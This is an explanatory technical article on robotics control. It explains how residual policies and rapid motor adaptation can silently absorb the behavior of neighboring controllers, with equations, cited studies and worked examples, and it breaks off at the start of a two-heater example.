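# Residual policies and rapid online adaptation that silently encode the behavior of neighboring controllers

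## What are the controllers in question, and what is a neighbor?

A residual policy is a learned function that adds a correction to the output of an existing controller. In rapid online adaptation, a related technique, a neural network uses the robot's most recent motion to estimate current conditions, such as the weight of its load or how slippery the floor is, and the controller adjusts to the estimate. Roboticists use both to make machines work in conditions the designers did not model exactly. Both can go wrong when a second controller acts on the same machine, because the correction may come to compensate partly for that controller. If somebody later retunes, replaces or switches off the second controller, the correction no longer fits.

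### Feedback control

The University of Illinois' *Introduction to Control*, a lecture for engineering students, uses a car's cruise control to name the parts of a control system. The driver picks a speed, which engineers call the reference or setpoint. A sensor on the wheels measures the actual speed, and the error is the desired speed minus the measured speed. The controller turns the error into a command, in this case a throttle angle, and a motor moves the throttle. The car is the plant, meaning the system under control, and hills and headwinds are disturbances.

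Feedback gets good performance from a plant that the designer knows only roughly. Nobody knows a car well enough, for example, to calculate in advance a fixed throttle angle that will keep it at 100 km/h, because passengers change its mass, roads slope, and models of engines and tires are imprecise.

The simplest controller multiplies the error by a constant, the gain. With a gain of 2 percent of throttle per km/h, a car going 95 km/h when the driver asked for 100 gets 10 percent more throttle. Such a controller leaves a small error on a long hill, because it supplies extra throttle only while the car is too slow. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to a control textbook, describes the usual fix, an integral term that builds up for as long as an error lasts and so drives it to zero.

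A gain suits a particular plant. PAC World's *Smart Grid*, a trade-press column, describes a solar facility whose controller held the voltage steady by adjusting reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that supports voltage but does no net work. In winter 2021, the facility's connection to the transmission system switched from a network to a single, weaker line. The controller overcorrected, pushing reactive power up and down, and the voltage took seven minutes to settle. Engineers lowered the gain and repeated the switch, and the site responded as they wanted. The original settings had not changed during the first switch, but they no longer matched the grid.

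### Policies and simulation

Machine-learning researchers call a controller a policy: a function that takes the state of a system (positions, speeds and so on) and returns an action. Cruise control is a policy in this sense, though a person wrote it. Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. Each action earns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to make the expected total as large as possible. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, write the quantity in the standard way:

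$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum inside the brackets is the return. The reward depends on what happened, regardless of the cause, so a robot that stays upright because something else is propping it up gets the same reward as one that balances by itself.

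Trial and error on a real machine is slow and breaks things. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) judged in *RMA*, a paper on a four-legged walking robot, that even three to five minutes of real walking data might be infeasible to collect on rocky ground, because an inexperienced robot would keep falling. Falls in simulation do no damage. In *ProxFly*, Zhang, Zhang and Mueller (2024) trained a drone controller on 5,000 simulated flights of 20 seconds each, which took 15 minutes on a laptop and covered about 28 hours of flying.

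No simulator is exact, however, and researchers call the difference between simulation and the world the reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's mistakes. They list friction, falling battery voltage and people among the sources of error. They note that simulated humans usually follow fixed motion patterns with a few basic reactions, and a policy may exploit those wrong assumptions. The same ought to hold for another automatic controller that a simulator models crudely, though this is an inference from their work, which does not report it as a finding.

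The standard precaution is domain randomization, which means varying the simulator's parameters during training so that the policy works across a range of conditions. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, traces the visual version to 2017, when researchers trained a detector on synthetic images with random textures and lighting. A year later, others varied mass, friction, damping and delay for a robot that pushed objects. Kumar and colleagues varied the friction coefficient from 0.05 to 4.5 and the payload from 0 to 6 kg. A policy trained for such varied conditions tends to be cautious, and so slower or less efficient than one built for known conditions. He and Xu add that researchers still choose the ranges largely by experience. If they overlook a condition, training will cover it only by luck.

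### Two kinds of learned correction

A residual policy adds a learned correction to the command of an existing controller, called the nominal controller, which is left unchanged. The nominal controller can be hand-designed or learned. *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) started from a hand-written routine that pushed a block to a target. When the block was made slippery, the routine knocked it off the table, and the residual policy learned to correct this.

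An adaptation module is a network that estimates current conditions from recent states and actions and passes the estimate to the policy. The estimate is a short vector called the extrinsics. In RMA, the module computes a vector with eight entries from the last half second of motion. Training ends before the robot walks in the real world, and from then on the policy is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed while its inputs, including the extrinsics, keep changing.

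Kumar and colleagues say the extrinsics need not be correct "in some 'ground truth' sense", provided they lead to the right action. This is a reasonable engineering choice, because some physical parameters have identical effects on anything the robot can measure, so it cannot determine the true value of each. It also means that no entry in the extrinsics vector has to represent friction, payload, or any other named quantity.

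### Neighbors

A neighbor is another controller, separately designed or operated, whose actions affect the same plant. A gust of wind also affects the plant, but it is not a neighbor because it has no feedback loop and no firmware that someone could update.

For example, Zhang and colleagues flew a small quadcopter half a meter above a larger one. The downwash from the upper rotors pushes the lower drone down, reduces its propellers' thrust and twists it sideways. The residual policy on the lower drone receives only that drone's own state and commands. Its training included no aircraft above, and instead used random forces with periods of two to eight seconds, random torques and random losses of propeller thrust. In real flight, the upper drone's controller determines where that drone hovers and how hard its rotors work, and therefore which disturbances the lower drone must counteract.

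Robots that carry a shared load are neighbors because they exert forces on each other through it. In *Multi-Quadruped Cooperative Object Transport* (2025), several four-legged robots pinch an unattached object between them, lift it and carry it. A planner supplies the contact points, a start signal and the speed, while each robot's own controller has to keep contact and regulate its force. *PAINT* (2026), a method for robots that carry a load with a person or with each other, explains that the forces from the leader and the teammates combine through a rigid load, and each robot measures only its local share. A heavy box and a partner that lifts too little can thus produce much the same reading. In the robot teams of *PAINT*, and in *Learning Multi-Humanoid Pickup and Transport via Decentralized Object-Centric Control* (2026), every robot runs the same policy, so each controller's neighbors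 are copies of itself. This would not be true in a warehouse with machines from two manufacturers.

On a power line, neighboring controllers may be inverters a street apart. An inverter turns direct current from solar panels or batteries into alternating current for the grid. Many inverters also regulate voltage. Each measures the voltage where it connects and injects or absorbs reactive power in proportion to the deviation, and the slope of that response is its gain. Each inverter's output shifts the voltage that the others on the line measure. *Real-Time Local Volt/VAR Control Under External Disturbances with High PV Penetration* (2017) derives a condition on the slopes that guarantees stability, and notes that clouds, changes in load or a rearranged line can make an unchanged slope unstable. Stability also depends on the settings of other inverters on the line. *Adaptive Control of Distributed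 Energy Resources for Distribution Grid Voltage Stability* (2022) reports a simulation on a standard test network in which unstable settings on a portion of the inverters at each node were enough to make the grid voltage oscillate.

In each of these cases, a controller has to deal with the effective plant, meaning the plant as it appears to that controller, with the neighbor's reactions included. FBSwiki lists this coupling among the drawbacks of feedback in general. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning, where one agent's expected return can change when other agents update their policies, even if its own policy and the physical environment stay the same.

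Training rewards a learned correction for making the effective plant behave well, and the effective plant includes the neighbor. Likewise, the extrinsics summarize whatever shows up in the recent motion, including the neighbor's pushes along with the friction and the payload. The correction therefore fits the plant and the neighbor together. This does no harm while the neighbor stays the same, and it may well be why the system performs as well as it does. Once somebody changes the neighbor, part of the correction is wrong, and engineers can't look up which part because the correction doesn't separate the neighbor's effects from the plant's.

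### Three senses of "silent"

People can mean three different things when they call such a dependence silent, and the remedies differ.

A neighboring controller's settings may change without anyone announcing it. ESIG's *November 25 2025 Meeting Recap* (2025) summarizes a forum on connecting solar and battery plants to the grid, where staff of the power company AES said that inverter settings may change during commercial operation "intentionally or unintentionally". Participants raised firmware updates as one possible cause. At one plant, AES had found a set of inverters with different settings from all the rest. The company asks manufacturers to alert it when settings change, and it wants its own monitoring system to raise an alarm as well. Better record-keeping would fix most cases like this, provided that the operator of the learned correction is also told about the changes.

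It is also possible that no measured error rose. A controller with an integral term is designed to produce this effect. If a brake drags, the controller holds the car's speed, and only the throttle angle shows the fault. Average scores can also hide a change. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two simulated agents, one of which signals a color while the other moves to the matching landmark. Halfway through training, they reassigned the colors. The average return differed only subtly from that of undisturbed runs. A statistical detector on the raw returns caught the change in only one of three runs, more than 4,000 episodes late. Smoothing the returns first cut the delay to about 52 episodes but produced some 300 false alarms before the change. Their proposed detector took about 262 episodes, with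 eight false alarms. They changed the task rather than a teammate, and the agents kept learning throughout, so the experiment is only an analogy for a frozen policy with a new neighbor, but it does give a reason not to rely on an average score.

In other cases the error is obvious but its cause is hard to trace. On November 21, 2021, an oil-fired plant on the Hawaiian island of Kauai failed while it was supplying about 60 percent of the island's load. Four plants with batteries and inverters, all running conventional control loops with no learned correction, took over within about 50 milliseconds. But their power output and the grid frequency then oscillated 18 to 20 times a second for about a minute. Hoke, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *Field Verification of Grid-Forming Inverter-Based Power Plant Performance for Transmission System Reliability* that recorders picked up the oscillation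 throughout the island. To find its source, the utility, a plant owner and a national laboratory compared the timing of the swings at each plant, calculated where the oscillating energy came from and rebuilt the event in simulation. Most of this would have been impossible without fault-recorder data, and one of the four plants had no high-speed recording.

Learning makes the tracing even harder. *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (2025) describes how, when several agents learn at once, reward fluctuations caused by an agent's own actions are hard to distinguish from those caused by the others' changing policies. This biases the agent's estimates of its own performance.

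Researchers rarely test this exact failure under this name. The obvious experiment is a swap test, which runs a frozen policy with a neighbor different from the one it was trained with and measures what changes. Most related work swaps something else. *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (2026) changes the low-level controller inside the robot itself and finds that ordinary observations do not identify which controller is active, so a policy trained on mixed demonstrations averages over conflicting strategies. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) introduces faults into simulated walking bodies and shows that a residual controller recovers much of the lost performance. *PAINT* comes closer, since it runs one transport policy with different human leaders and in teams of two to four robots. But the policy was designed to be insensitive to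 its partner, so the experiment tests a remedy more than it measures the failure.

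## How do residual policies and adaptation modules learn their corrections?

Roboticists introduced residual policies in 2018 and rapid motor adaptation in 2021, and both remain in use. A residual policy stores its whole correction in network weights that are fixed after training, whereas an adaptation module keeps producing new estimates while the robot moves. L1 adaptive control, an older method from control engineering, addresses the same problem without training, and some researchers now add it to learned policies.

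### Residual policies

Silver and colleagues write the command that goes to the robot as a sum:

$$\pi_\theta(s) = \pi(s) + f_\theta(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state, $\pi$ is the nominal controller, and $f_\theta$ is a neural network with weights $\theta$. Training adjusts only $\theta$, and $\pi$ does not depend on $\theta$, so the learning algorithm never has to differentiate $\pi$. The nominal controller can therefore be a set of hand-written if-then rules or a planner that solves an optimization problem at every step.

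Researchers usually state a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Besides the states, actions and discounted rewards, it includes a transition function $T(s, a, s')$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Silver and colleagues fold the nominal controller into the transition function:

$$T^{(\pi)}(s, a, s') = T(s,\ \pi(s) + a,\ s')$$

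In the residual MDP, the actions are corrections and, for the learning algorithm, the nominal controller is part of the plant. Any standard algorithm can therefore train the correction. But each nominal controller has its own residual MDP, and training solves only the one for the controller it was run with.

Suppose that $a^*(s)$ is the best action in each state. A perfectly trained residual policy outputs the difference, $f(s) = a^*(s) - \pi(s)$. If somebody later replaces $\pi$ with another controller $\pi'$ and leaves the residual alone, the robot executes

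$$\pi'(s) + f(s) = a^*(s) + [\pi'(s) - \pi(s)]$$

The whole change reaches the plant as an error, even if $\pi'$ is the better controller. Suppose the cruise control has a gain of 2 percent of throttle per km/h, but the ideal gain is 3. The residual learns to add 1. If an engineer then notices that the nominal gain is too low and raises it to 3, the car ends up with a gain of 4. The amount of harm depends on the car, but the retuned controller would have been ideal without the residual.

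A residual network with random initial weights would add random corrections and could immediately wreck a good controller. Silver and colleagues therefore initialize the network's last layer to zero, which makes the correction zero in every state, so training starts from exactly the nominal controller's behavior.

This was not quite enough, because their learning algorithm trains two networks. The actor outputs the correction, and the critic estimates the return that will follow an action. Training shifts the actor toward actions with high estimated returns. An untrained critic gives arbitrary estimates, which can pull the actor away from a good starting point. The remedy was a burn-in period in which only the critic learns, until its prediction error falls below a threshold. Even so, success rates dipped early in training before they recovered. A stricter threshold made the dip smaller but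 hardly changed training time.

In the slippery-block task, the residual corrects for a wrong assumption about the plant. Silver and colleagues tuned the pushing routine for a block with a friction coefficient of 1.0, where it nearly always succeeded. When they lowered the coefficient to 0.18, success fell to about 45 percent. When the block did not slide off the table, the gripper sometimes pushed it back and forth across the target. After a million simulated steps, the robot with the residual succeeded almost every time. A network trained from scratch had not touched the block by then, though it caught up later.

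In a pick-and-place task, Silver and colleagues raised the gains of a working nominal controller until the arm overshot and oscillated, which cut its success rate to about half. Adding a learned residual restored it to 100 percent, with roughly a tenth of the training that a network needed without the nominal controller. This residual corrects for one particular set of bad gains. If the good gains were restored, the residual would still apply its correction and, by the arithmetic above, make the arm too sluggish or wrong in some other way. This is an inference, because they tested the residuals with the nominal controllers they had trained with.

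A residual must also work under conditions it cannot observe. In the hardest of the 2018 tasks, a simulated robot used a hook to drag 100 different objects over a table with randomly placed bumps, and its inputs included neither the object's shape nor the bumps. The residual raised the success rate from 55 percent to just under 80 percent. Because its inputs did not distinguish the cases, it learned a way of moving the hook that worked for most of them, such as reaching around at a wider angle.

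Johannink and colleagues published the same idea at about the same time in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*. Silver and colleagues credit them with showing its value on real robots in a block-insertion task. Johannink and colleagues also examined varied starting positions, control noise and the move from simulation to reality.

### Newer nominal controllers

The nominal controllers of 2018 were mostly hand-written. By 2025, many were large networks that imitate human demonstrations, and some of these choose their actions partly at random. In *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025) explain that this randomness breaks an assumption in the original method, whose critic rates a correction from the state and the correction alone. That works if the state determines what the nominal controller will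 do. If the controller sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the same correction may help one time and cause a collision the next.

Their critic instead rates the combined action, the nominal command plus the correction, so its rating does not depend on how much of the action came from each source. The actor still receives only the state. In tests with one type of nominal controller, a residual that used the new critic alone improved on that controller in only the easiest of three simulated tasks, lifting a block. The full method, which also confined early corrections to states where the nominal controller was uncertain, did better on all three.

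Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, go further and give the nominal command to the residual policy as well:

$$a = a_{\text{base}} + f_\theta(s,\ a_{\text{base}})$$

One experiment used a real wheeled humanoid with two five-fingered hands. The nominal controller had learned from about 1,000 demonstrations to pick up objects and put them in a tote, but it succeeded with a small woolly ball only 14 percent of the time, mostly because the hand hovered or missed. With that controller frozen, a residual trained on the robot raised success to 64 percent after 134 attempts, about 15 minutes of motion. For handing a package from one hand to the other, 343 attempts raised success from 23 to 64 percent. The algorithm reuses old data, which made training on real hardware practical. In a simulated task of putting a lid on a box, it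 needed 200,000 steps, compared with 40 million for an earlier residual method.

In principle, a residual policy that takes the nominal command as input can compensate for changes in that command. If the network learned the exact rule $f = a^*(s) - a_{\text{base}}$, any retuning of the nominal controller would cancel out. But the network is trained only on commands from one frozen controller, so it has to extrapolate when it receives a command that this controller would never have given in the current state. Ankile and colleagues did not test how well it extrapolates by swapping the nominal controller. They do report that the learned behavior may stay close to the nominal controller's, and that the method cannot discover fundamentally different strategies.

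Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) made the opposite choice in *Residual MPC*. Their nominal controller is a model predictive controller, which uses a physical model to plan the next dozen steps, executes the first and then plans again, 100 times a second. It drives the joints of a 25 kg humanoid, and a residual network adds a scaled-down correction to the leg torques:

$$\tau = \tau_{\text{MPC}} + \lambda\, \tau_{\text{residual}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

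At first the network's inputs included the planner's torques and predicted states. This made transfer to another simulator and to the real robot less reliable, because those quantities depended too much on details of the training simulator. The final version's inputs are the robot's state, the timing of the steps and a single number from the planner, the value of its plan. Together, the planner and network tracked forward speeds over a range about 78 percent wider than the planner alone. The network also stopped the knees from colliding in fast turns, which the planner had no constraint to prevent.

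Jeon and colleagues also changed the nominal controller after training, which is the most direct test here of how much a residual depends on it. In simulation, they altered the gait so that both feet were sometimes on the ground or both in the air. The robot could not walk stably with these gaits using the planner alone, but it could using the planner and residual together. They also doubled the height of the swinging foot from 7.5 to 15 cm, and the robot then crossed terrain that required higher steps. They report being surprised by the results.

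This probably doesn't contradict the arithmetic above, which assumes that the best action stays the same when the nominal controller changes. A new gait changes the best action, but the planner's commands change with it, so the correction needed from the residual, such as help when a foot lands, may stay much the same. The network's inputs also include the step timing, which gave it some information about the new gait. A residual that compensates for errors in the physical model can plausibly remain useful when the planner's instructions change, while one that compensates for bad gains has no use once the gains are good.

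Some of the humanoid's corrections look like the second sort. The residual torques pointed almost exactly opposite to the planner's near the moment when a foot landed or lifted off. The planner requires the heel and toe to touch down together, and the residual had learned to counteract this. If an engineer gave the planner a proper heel-to-toe step, the network might keep opposing the planner's torques when they no longer needed correction, but nobody appears to have tried this change.

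Residual policies are still an active method in 2026, for example in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*.

### Rapid motor adaptation

The robot with the hook learned only one way of moving because it had no information about the bumps. Rapid motor adaptation gives the policy an estimate of the hidden conditions, so it can act differently in each. Kumar and colleagues do the training in two phases, both in simulation.

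In the first phase, the policy gets help that a real robot could not have. The simulator passes on 17 numbers: three for the mass of the payload and its position, twelve for the strength of the motors, one for friction and one for the height of the terrain under the feet. Roboticists call such information privileged. An encoder network $\mu$ compresses these numbers, $e_t$, into the eight extrinsics, $z_t$. The policy receives the extrinsics together with the robot's state $x_t$ and its own previous action, and outputs a desired position for each of the twelve joints:

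$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t,\ a_{t-1},\ z_t)$$

Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together. The reward increases with forward speed up to 0.35 m/s and decreases with sideways drift, wasted effort, jerky motion and slipping feet. Kumar and colleagues had to start with very small penalties because the robot learned to stand still when they used full ones. This phase took 1.2 billion simulated steps, about a day on a desktop computer. No term in the reward depends on what the eight numbers stand for, so the encoder keeps whatever information helps the policy increase its reward and discards the rest.

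The second phase removes the need for privileged information. When a robot commands a joint to move, the actual movement differs from the command, and the difference depends on the load, the friction and so on. The adaptation module $\phi$ therefore estimates the extrinsics from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

$$\hat{z}_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\ a_{t-50:t-1})$$

The simulator can compute the true extrinsics $z_t$ at every moment, so the adaptation module is trained by ordinary supervised learning to minimize the squared difference between its estimate $\hat{z}_t$ and $z_t$.

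The module also needs to learn from bad walking. If the policy used the true extrinsics while gathering data, the data would contain only good walking, and the module would be useless as soon as the robot stumbled. Kumar and colleagues therefore let the robot walk with the module's own estimates, which are close to random at first, and label the resulting data with the true values. They then retrain the module and repeat. This phase took three hours.

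On the robot, the policy runs 100 times a second and the adaptation module runs 10 times a second. The two are not synchronized, so the policy uses the module's latest estimate. A single network that took the whole history as input performed worse. It produced unnatural gaits, and the robot's small computer could run it only 10 times a second.

The policy sends joint positions to a simpler controller, which turns them into motor torques with fixed gains. Kumar and colleagues varied those gains a little in training, the main one between 50 and 60, but left them out of the 17 privileged numbers, so the true extrinsics are the same whatever the gains are. This matters for any robot with several controllers, because the module only has to estimate the effects of conditions its designers listed. A condition missing from the list can affect the estimate only by accident, through its effect on the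 motion.

The simulated tests were somewhat harsher than training. Payloads went up to 7 kg instead of 6, for example, and conditions changed at random about once a second. The success rates are averages over three training runs with 1,000 trials each.

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Expert, given the true extrinsics | 76.2% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
| Robust policy, with domain randomization and no extrinsics | 62.4% |
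| Policy with direct estimates of the 17 parameters | 56.5% |
| Rapid motor adaptation with the module off | 52.1% |
| Policy with extrinsics tuned on new trial runs | 41.7% |

Using half a second of history, the adaptation module recovered nearly all the benefit of knowing the true extrinsics. When Kumar and colleagues switched it off, the policy did worse than the robust policy, which never received extrinsics. A policy trained with an estimate comes to depend on that estimate being accurate.

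Estimating the actual friction, mass and motor strengths gave much worse results (56.5 percent) than estimating the extrinsics, which are eight numbers with no fixed meaning. This supports the view of Kumar and colleagues that the extrinsics need not match the real physical conditions. Two conditions that call for the same response can share the same extrinsics, which makes the extrinsics easier for the module to estimate but a poor guide to what has changed.

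Kumar and colleagues wrapped the real robot's feet in plastic and sent it across an oily plastic sheet, which it crossed in 90 percent of runs. In the run they analyze, the feet began to slip after about two seconds, and two of the eight estimated extrinsics shifted. The robot then recovered roughly its old stepping rhythm, with somewhat higher knee torque, but the extrinsics did not return to their old values because the floor was still slippery. When they threw a 5 kg load onto the robot's back in mid-walk, the body dipped and rose again, while two other extrinsics jumped and stayed at their new values. In both cases, someone watching only the gait would soon have noticed little wrong, but the change would still have been visible in a log of the extrinsics.

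These results are from 2021, on a small 12 kg robot, and no longer reflect what walking robots can do. The approach is still in use, though, and *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (2026) also adapts a robot's behavior from context.

### L1 adaptive control and the lumped disturbance

Control engineers had been estimating unknown conditions during operation long before this. L1 adaptive control, which takes its name from a mathematical norm, has had a textbook since 2010. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control*, add it to policies that have already finished training. They split the motion of the plant into a part that the designer's model explains and a remainder:

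$$\dot{x} = F_{\text{nom}}(x, u) + \sigma(t, x, u)$$

Here $\dot{x}$ is the rate at which the state changes, $u$ is the command, and $F_{\text{nom}}$ is the nominal model. The remainder $\sigma$ is the lumped disturbance. It has two ingredients:

$$\sigma(t, x, u) = g(x)(\Lambda - I)u + d(t, x)$$

The function $g$ describes how commands affect the motion, and $I$ is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. $\Lambda$ is the share of each command that takes effect, such as 0.6 for a motor that has lost 40 percent of its strength. The term $d$ covers wrong parameters, physics missing from the model and outside forces. Most older adaptive controllers estimate particular unknown parameters. L1 control instead makes one estimate of the total effect of all these errors, so it cannot distinguish a heavy load from a weak motor if both slow the machine equally.

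The estimate comes from a prediction that runs alongside the real plant. The predictor computes where the state should go according to the nominal model and the current estimate $\hat{\sigma}$. The gap between the predicted and the measured state, $\tilde{x} = \hat{x} - x$, reveals what the estimate has missed:

$$\dot{\hat{x}} = F_{\text{nom}}(x, u) + \hat{\sigma} - a\tilde{x}$$

Every $T$ seconds, the adaptive law turns the gap into a new estimate:

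$$\hat{\sigma} = -\frac{a}{e^{aT} - 1}\,\tilde{x}$$

A low-pass filter then lets slow changes in the estimate through and dampens fast ones, so that noise does not shake the motors. The controller subtracts the filtered estimate from the policy's command.

In one of their simulations, Cheng and colleagues set $a = 10$ and $T = 0.002$ seconds, with a filter time constant of 5 milliseconds. Suppose a car used the same settings, and a headwind slowed it by 0.5 m/s² more than the model allows for. After the first 2 milliseconds, the predicted speed is about 1 mm/s too high. The adaptive law multiplies this error by −495 to estimate the disturbance as −0.49 m/s², which is 98 percent of the true value. After another 15 milliseconds, the filter has let through about 95 percent of the correction. A real car has slower sensors and a much slower engine, but the example shows that the method needs very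 little history.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the estimation error stays within a bound after the first interval, and that this bound shrinks toward zero as $T$ does. The proof assumes that the state and command stay within limits, the disturbance changes at a limited rate, and the measurements have no noise. It guarantees an accurate estimate but not that the robot succeeds.

A good estimate may also be of little use, because a controller can cancel only "matched" disturbances, which act where its commands act. A quadcopter's rotors push along its own vertical axis, so it can offset extra weight directly, but it has to tilt to resist a sideways wind. In simulation, a drone with L1 control flew close to its ideal path at two to five times its normal mass. In horizontal wind it still strayed from the path, though less than the drone without L1 control.

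Cheng and colleagues also ran hardware tests on a two-link arm that has to swing itself upright with a motor at only one joint. When they halved the motor's effect, an ordinary learned policy succeeded only with L1 control, while a policy trained with domain randomization succeeded without it. When they also added 450 grams to the arm, the randomized policy needed L1 control to succeed.

In the test with nothing added or weakened, combining the randomized policy with the L1 controller made the arm vibrate strongly near the upright position at the filter setting that suited most of the other policies. Cheng and colleagues attributed this to the policy's relatively high gain, which it had learned in order to withstand disturbances, and they had to slow the filter down. The policy and the L1 controller each worked as intended, but both were reacting to the same errors.

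*DATT* (Huang, Rana and colleagues, 2023) compares L1 control with a learned estimator for flying a drone. A policy trained in simulation takes an estimate of the outside force on the drone as one of its inputs. The estimate can come from L1 control or from a network that, like the module of Kumar and colleagues, reads the last 50 states and actions. In simulation, the network was slightly better, with an average distance from the path of 5.5 cm, compared with 6.2 cm for L1 control.

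On a real 40-gram drone, the order reversed and L1 control did better than the network. Huang and colleagues hung a cardboard plate under the drone, set up three fans and had it fly a zigzag path. The average error was 19.3 cm with the network and 16.1 cm with L1 control, and the drone crashed with no estimate. The spread of the results was 5 to 8 cm, so this one gap proves little, but L1 control had the lower error in all four combinations of path and disturbance that they tried. With the plate but no wind, the network was no better than having no estimate, and on the zigzag it was worse. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because the states and actions on the real drone differed from those in the simulator. L1 control avoids this mismatch because it uses no training data, but it depends on its nominal model.

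L1 control is used on new machines, including the 1.85 kg drone that Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *FLOAT Drone for Physical Interaction*. The drone hooks a drawer handle, pulls the drawer open and pushes it shut. The team chose L1 control to handle model errors, payload changes, altered airflow near the ground and outside forces without a force sensor.

### What changes while the robot runs

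*World Models as Reference Trajectories for Rapid Motor Adaptation* (Brito and McNamee, 2025) describes a method between a frozen residual and these estimators. The method adds a correction to a learned policy and keeps training the correction during operation. A second network, trained on the plant's behavior under normal conditions, predicts the next state. If the plant deviates from this prediction, the method adjusts the correction's weights until the motion matches the prediction again.

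| Method | What it stores | Where | How fast this changes in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual policy | A correction for every state | Network weights | Not at all once frozen |
| Rapid motor adaptation | An estimate of current conditions | Eight extrinsics | 10 times a second, from the last half second |
| | How to respond to the estimate | Policy weights | Not at all once frozen |
| L1 adaptive control | An estimate of the lumped disturbance | A few numbers, one for each state variable | Every 1 to 5 milliseconds in the tests of Cheng and colleagues |
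| Correction of Brito and McNamee | A correction for every state | Network weights | A small adjustment at every step |

The differences matter most when a disturbance ends. An L1 controller corrects its estimate at the next sample, and the old correction fades from the filter's output within a few hundredths of a second. An adaptation module's input covers only the last 50 steps, so after half a second it contains nothing from before the change. In Brito and McNamee's simulation of a point moving on a plane, the learned correction was stored in the weights, so it remained when they removed the disturbance. The point veered in the opposite direction, and removing the correction took further learning.

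A frozen residual in that position would keep veering until someone retrained it. Rapid motor adaptation is less exposed to this problem because its extrinsics are never more than a fraction of a second out of date. However, the policy that converts them into joint commands is as fixed as any frozen residual, and it was learned under training conditions.

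## How does a neighbor's behavior get into the correction?

A learned correction comes to fit the neighbor because the neighbor's reactions help determine what follows each of the policy's actions during training.

### The effective plant

Let $a$ be the action of the learner, meaning the controller in training, and $b$ the action of the neighbor. The function $T(s, a, b, s')$ gives the probability that the plant moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when both act, and it contains only physics. The neighbor's policy $\psi(b \mid s)$ gives the probability that it chooses $b$ in state $s$. The learner does not observe $b$, so the probabilities it has to deal with are averages over the neighbor's choices:

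$$P_\psi(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \psi(b \mid s)\, T(s, a, b, s')$$

Suppose two robots push a crate. The learner's push moves the crate 98 percent of the time if the neighbor also pushes, and 40 percent of the time if it doesn't. If the neighbor pushes 90 percent of the time, the learner's push works with probability 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.40, or about 92 percent. If the neighbor is retuned to push only half the time, the probability drops to 69 percent. The learner's effective plant has then changed, even though the crate, the floor and the learner are the same.

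Shi, Shishika and Wang (2026), in *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*, derive a version of this formula in which the learner moves first and the other agent responds to the result. They describe the other agent's behavior by a parameter $\kappa$, which might stand for a driver's aggressiveness. Although the physics, the reward and the starting states do not depend on $\kappa$, the learner's expected return does, because it is an average over $P_\psi$. The best policy therefore shifts when $\kappa$ changes, even if the neighbor is not an input to the policy. Their method estimates this shift.

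For a residual policy, the nominal controller $\pi$ is in the formula as well. Silver and colleagues folded it into the transition function, and adding a neighbor gives

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \psi(b \mid s)\, T(s,\ \pi(s) + a,\ b,\ s')$$

The engineer chose $\pi$ and can look up its code, but the neighbor's policy $\psi$ may belong to another company.

The formula assumes that the neighbor's action depends only on the current state. If the neighbor has an integral term, its action also depends on its accumulated error, which the learner usually can't measure.

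A harmful dependence needs coupling between the controllers, a neighbor that reacts, and too little variation in the neighbor during training.

*Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) defines an agent's influence as how much it can alter the transition probabilities by changing its policy. If the neighbor's influence is zero, $T$ does not depend on $b$, and $\psi$ drops out of the sum. One-way coupling is also fairly harmless. Skogestad and Postlethwaite show in *Multivariable Feedback Control* (2005) that a stable linear plant with one-way coupling and separate controllers is stable overall exactly when each loop is stable by itself. The neighbor can still disturb the learner, but no signal travels from the learner through the neighbor and back.

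A neighbor that reacts changes how strongly the plant responds to the learner's commands, which can make a control loop unstable. A neighbor with constant output adds a constant push without changing that response. The residual can still learn to correct for the push, and will then be off by that amount when the push stops.

When a neighboring controller's settings vary too little during training, a learner may be unable to separate the neighbor's behavior from the plant's. Control engineers know this problem from system identification, the estimation of a plant's properties from data. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives a small example in which the plant gain, controller gain and time constant are all unknown. Closed-loop data determine the time constant but cannot separate the two gains. *Teaching data-driven control* (2023) warns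 that an ordinary identification algorithm, run beside a fixed controller, often "identifies the plant in closed loop with the controller". The usual remedy is to add a known test signal to the controller's output. A reinforcement learner that trains beside a neighbor with fixed settings has no such signal from the neighbor's side, so it may explore thoroughly with its own actions and still learn only how the plant and neighbor behave together.

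### Two heaters: a worked example

The following example is an illustration, not a measurement. Two rooms share an open door, and each has a heater with its own controller. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the heater settings and $y_1$ and $y_2$ the temperatures, all written as deviations from a resting point:

$$y_1 = u_1 + 0.8\,u_2, \qquad y_2 = 0.8\,u_1 + u_2$$

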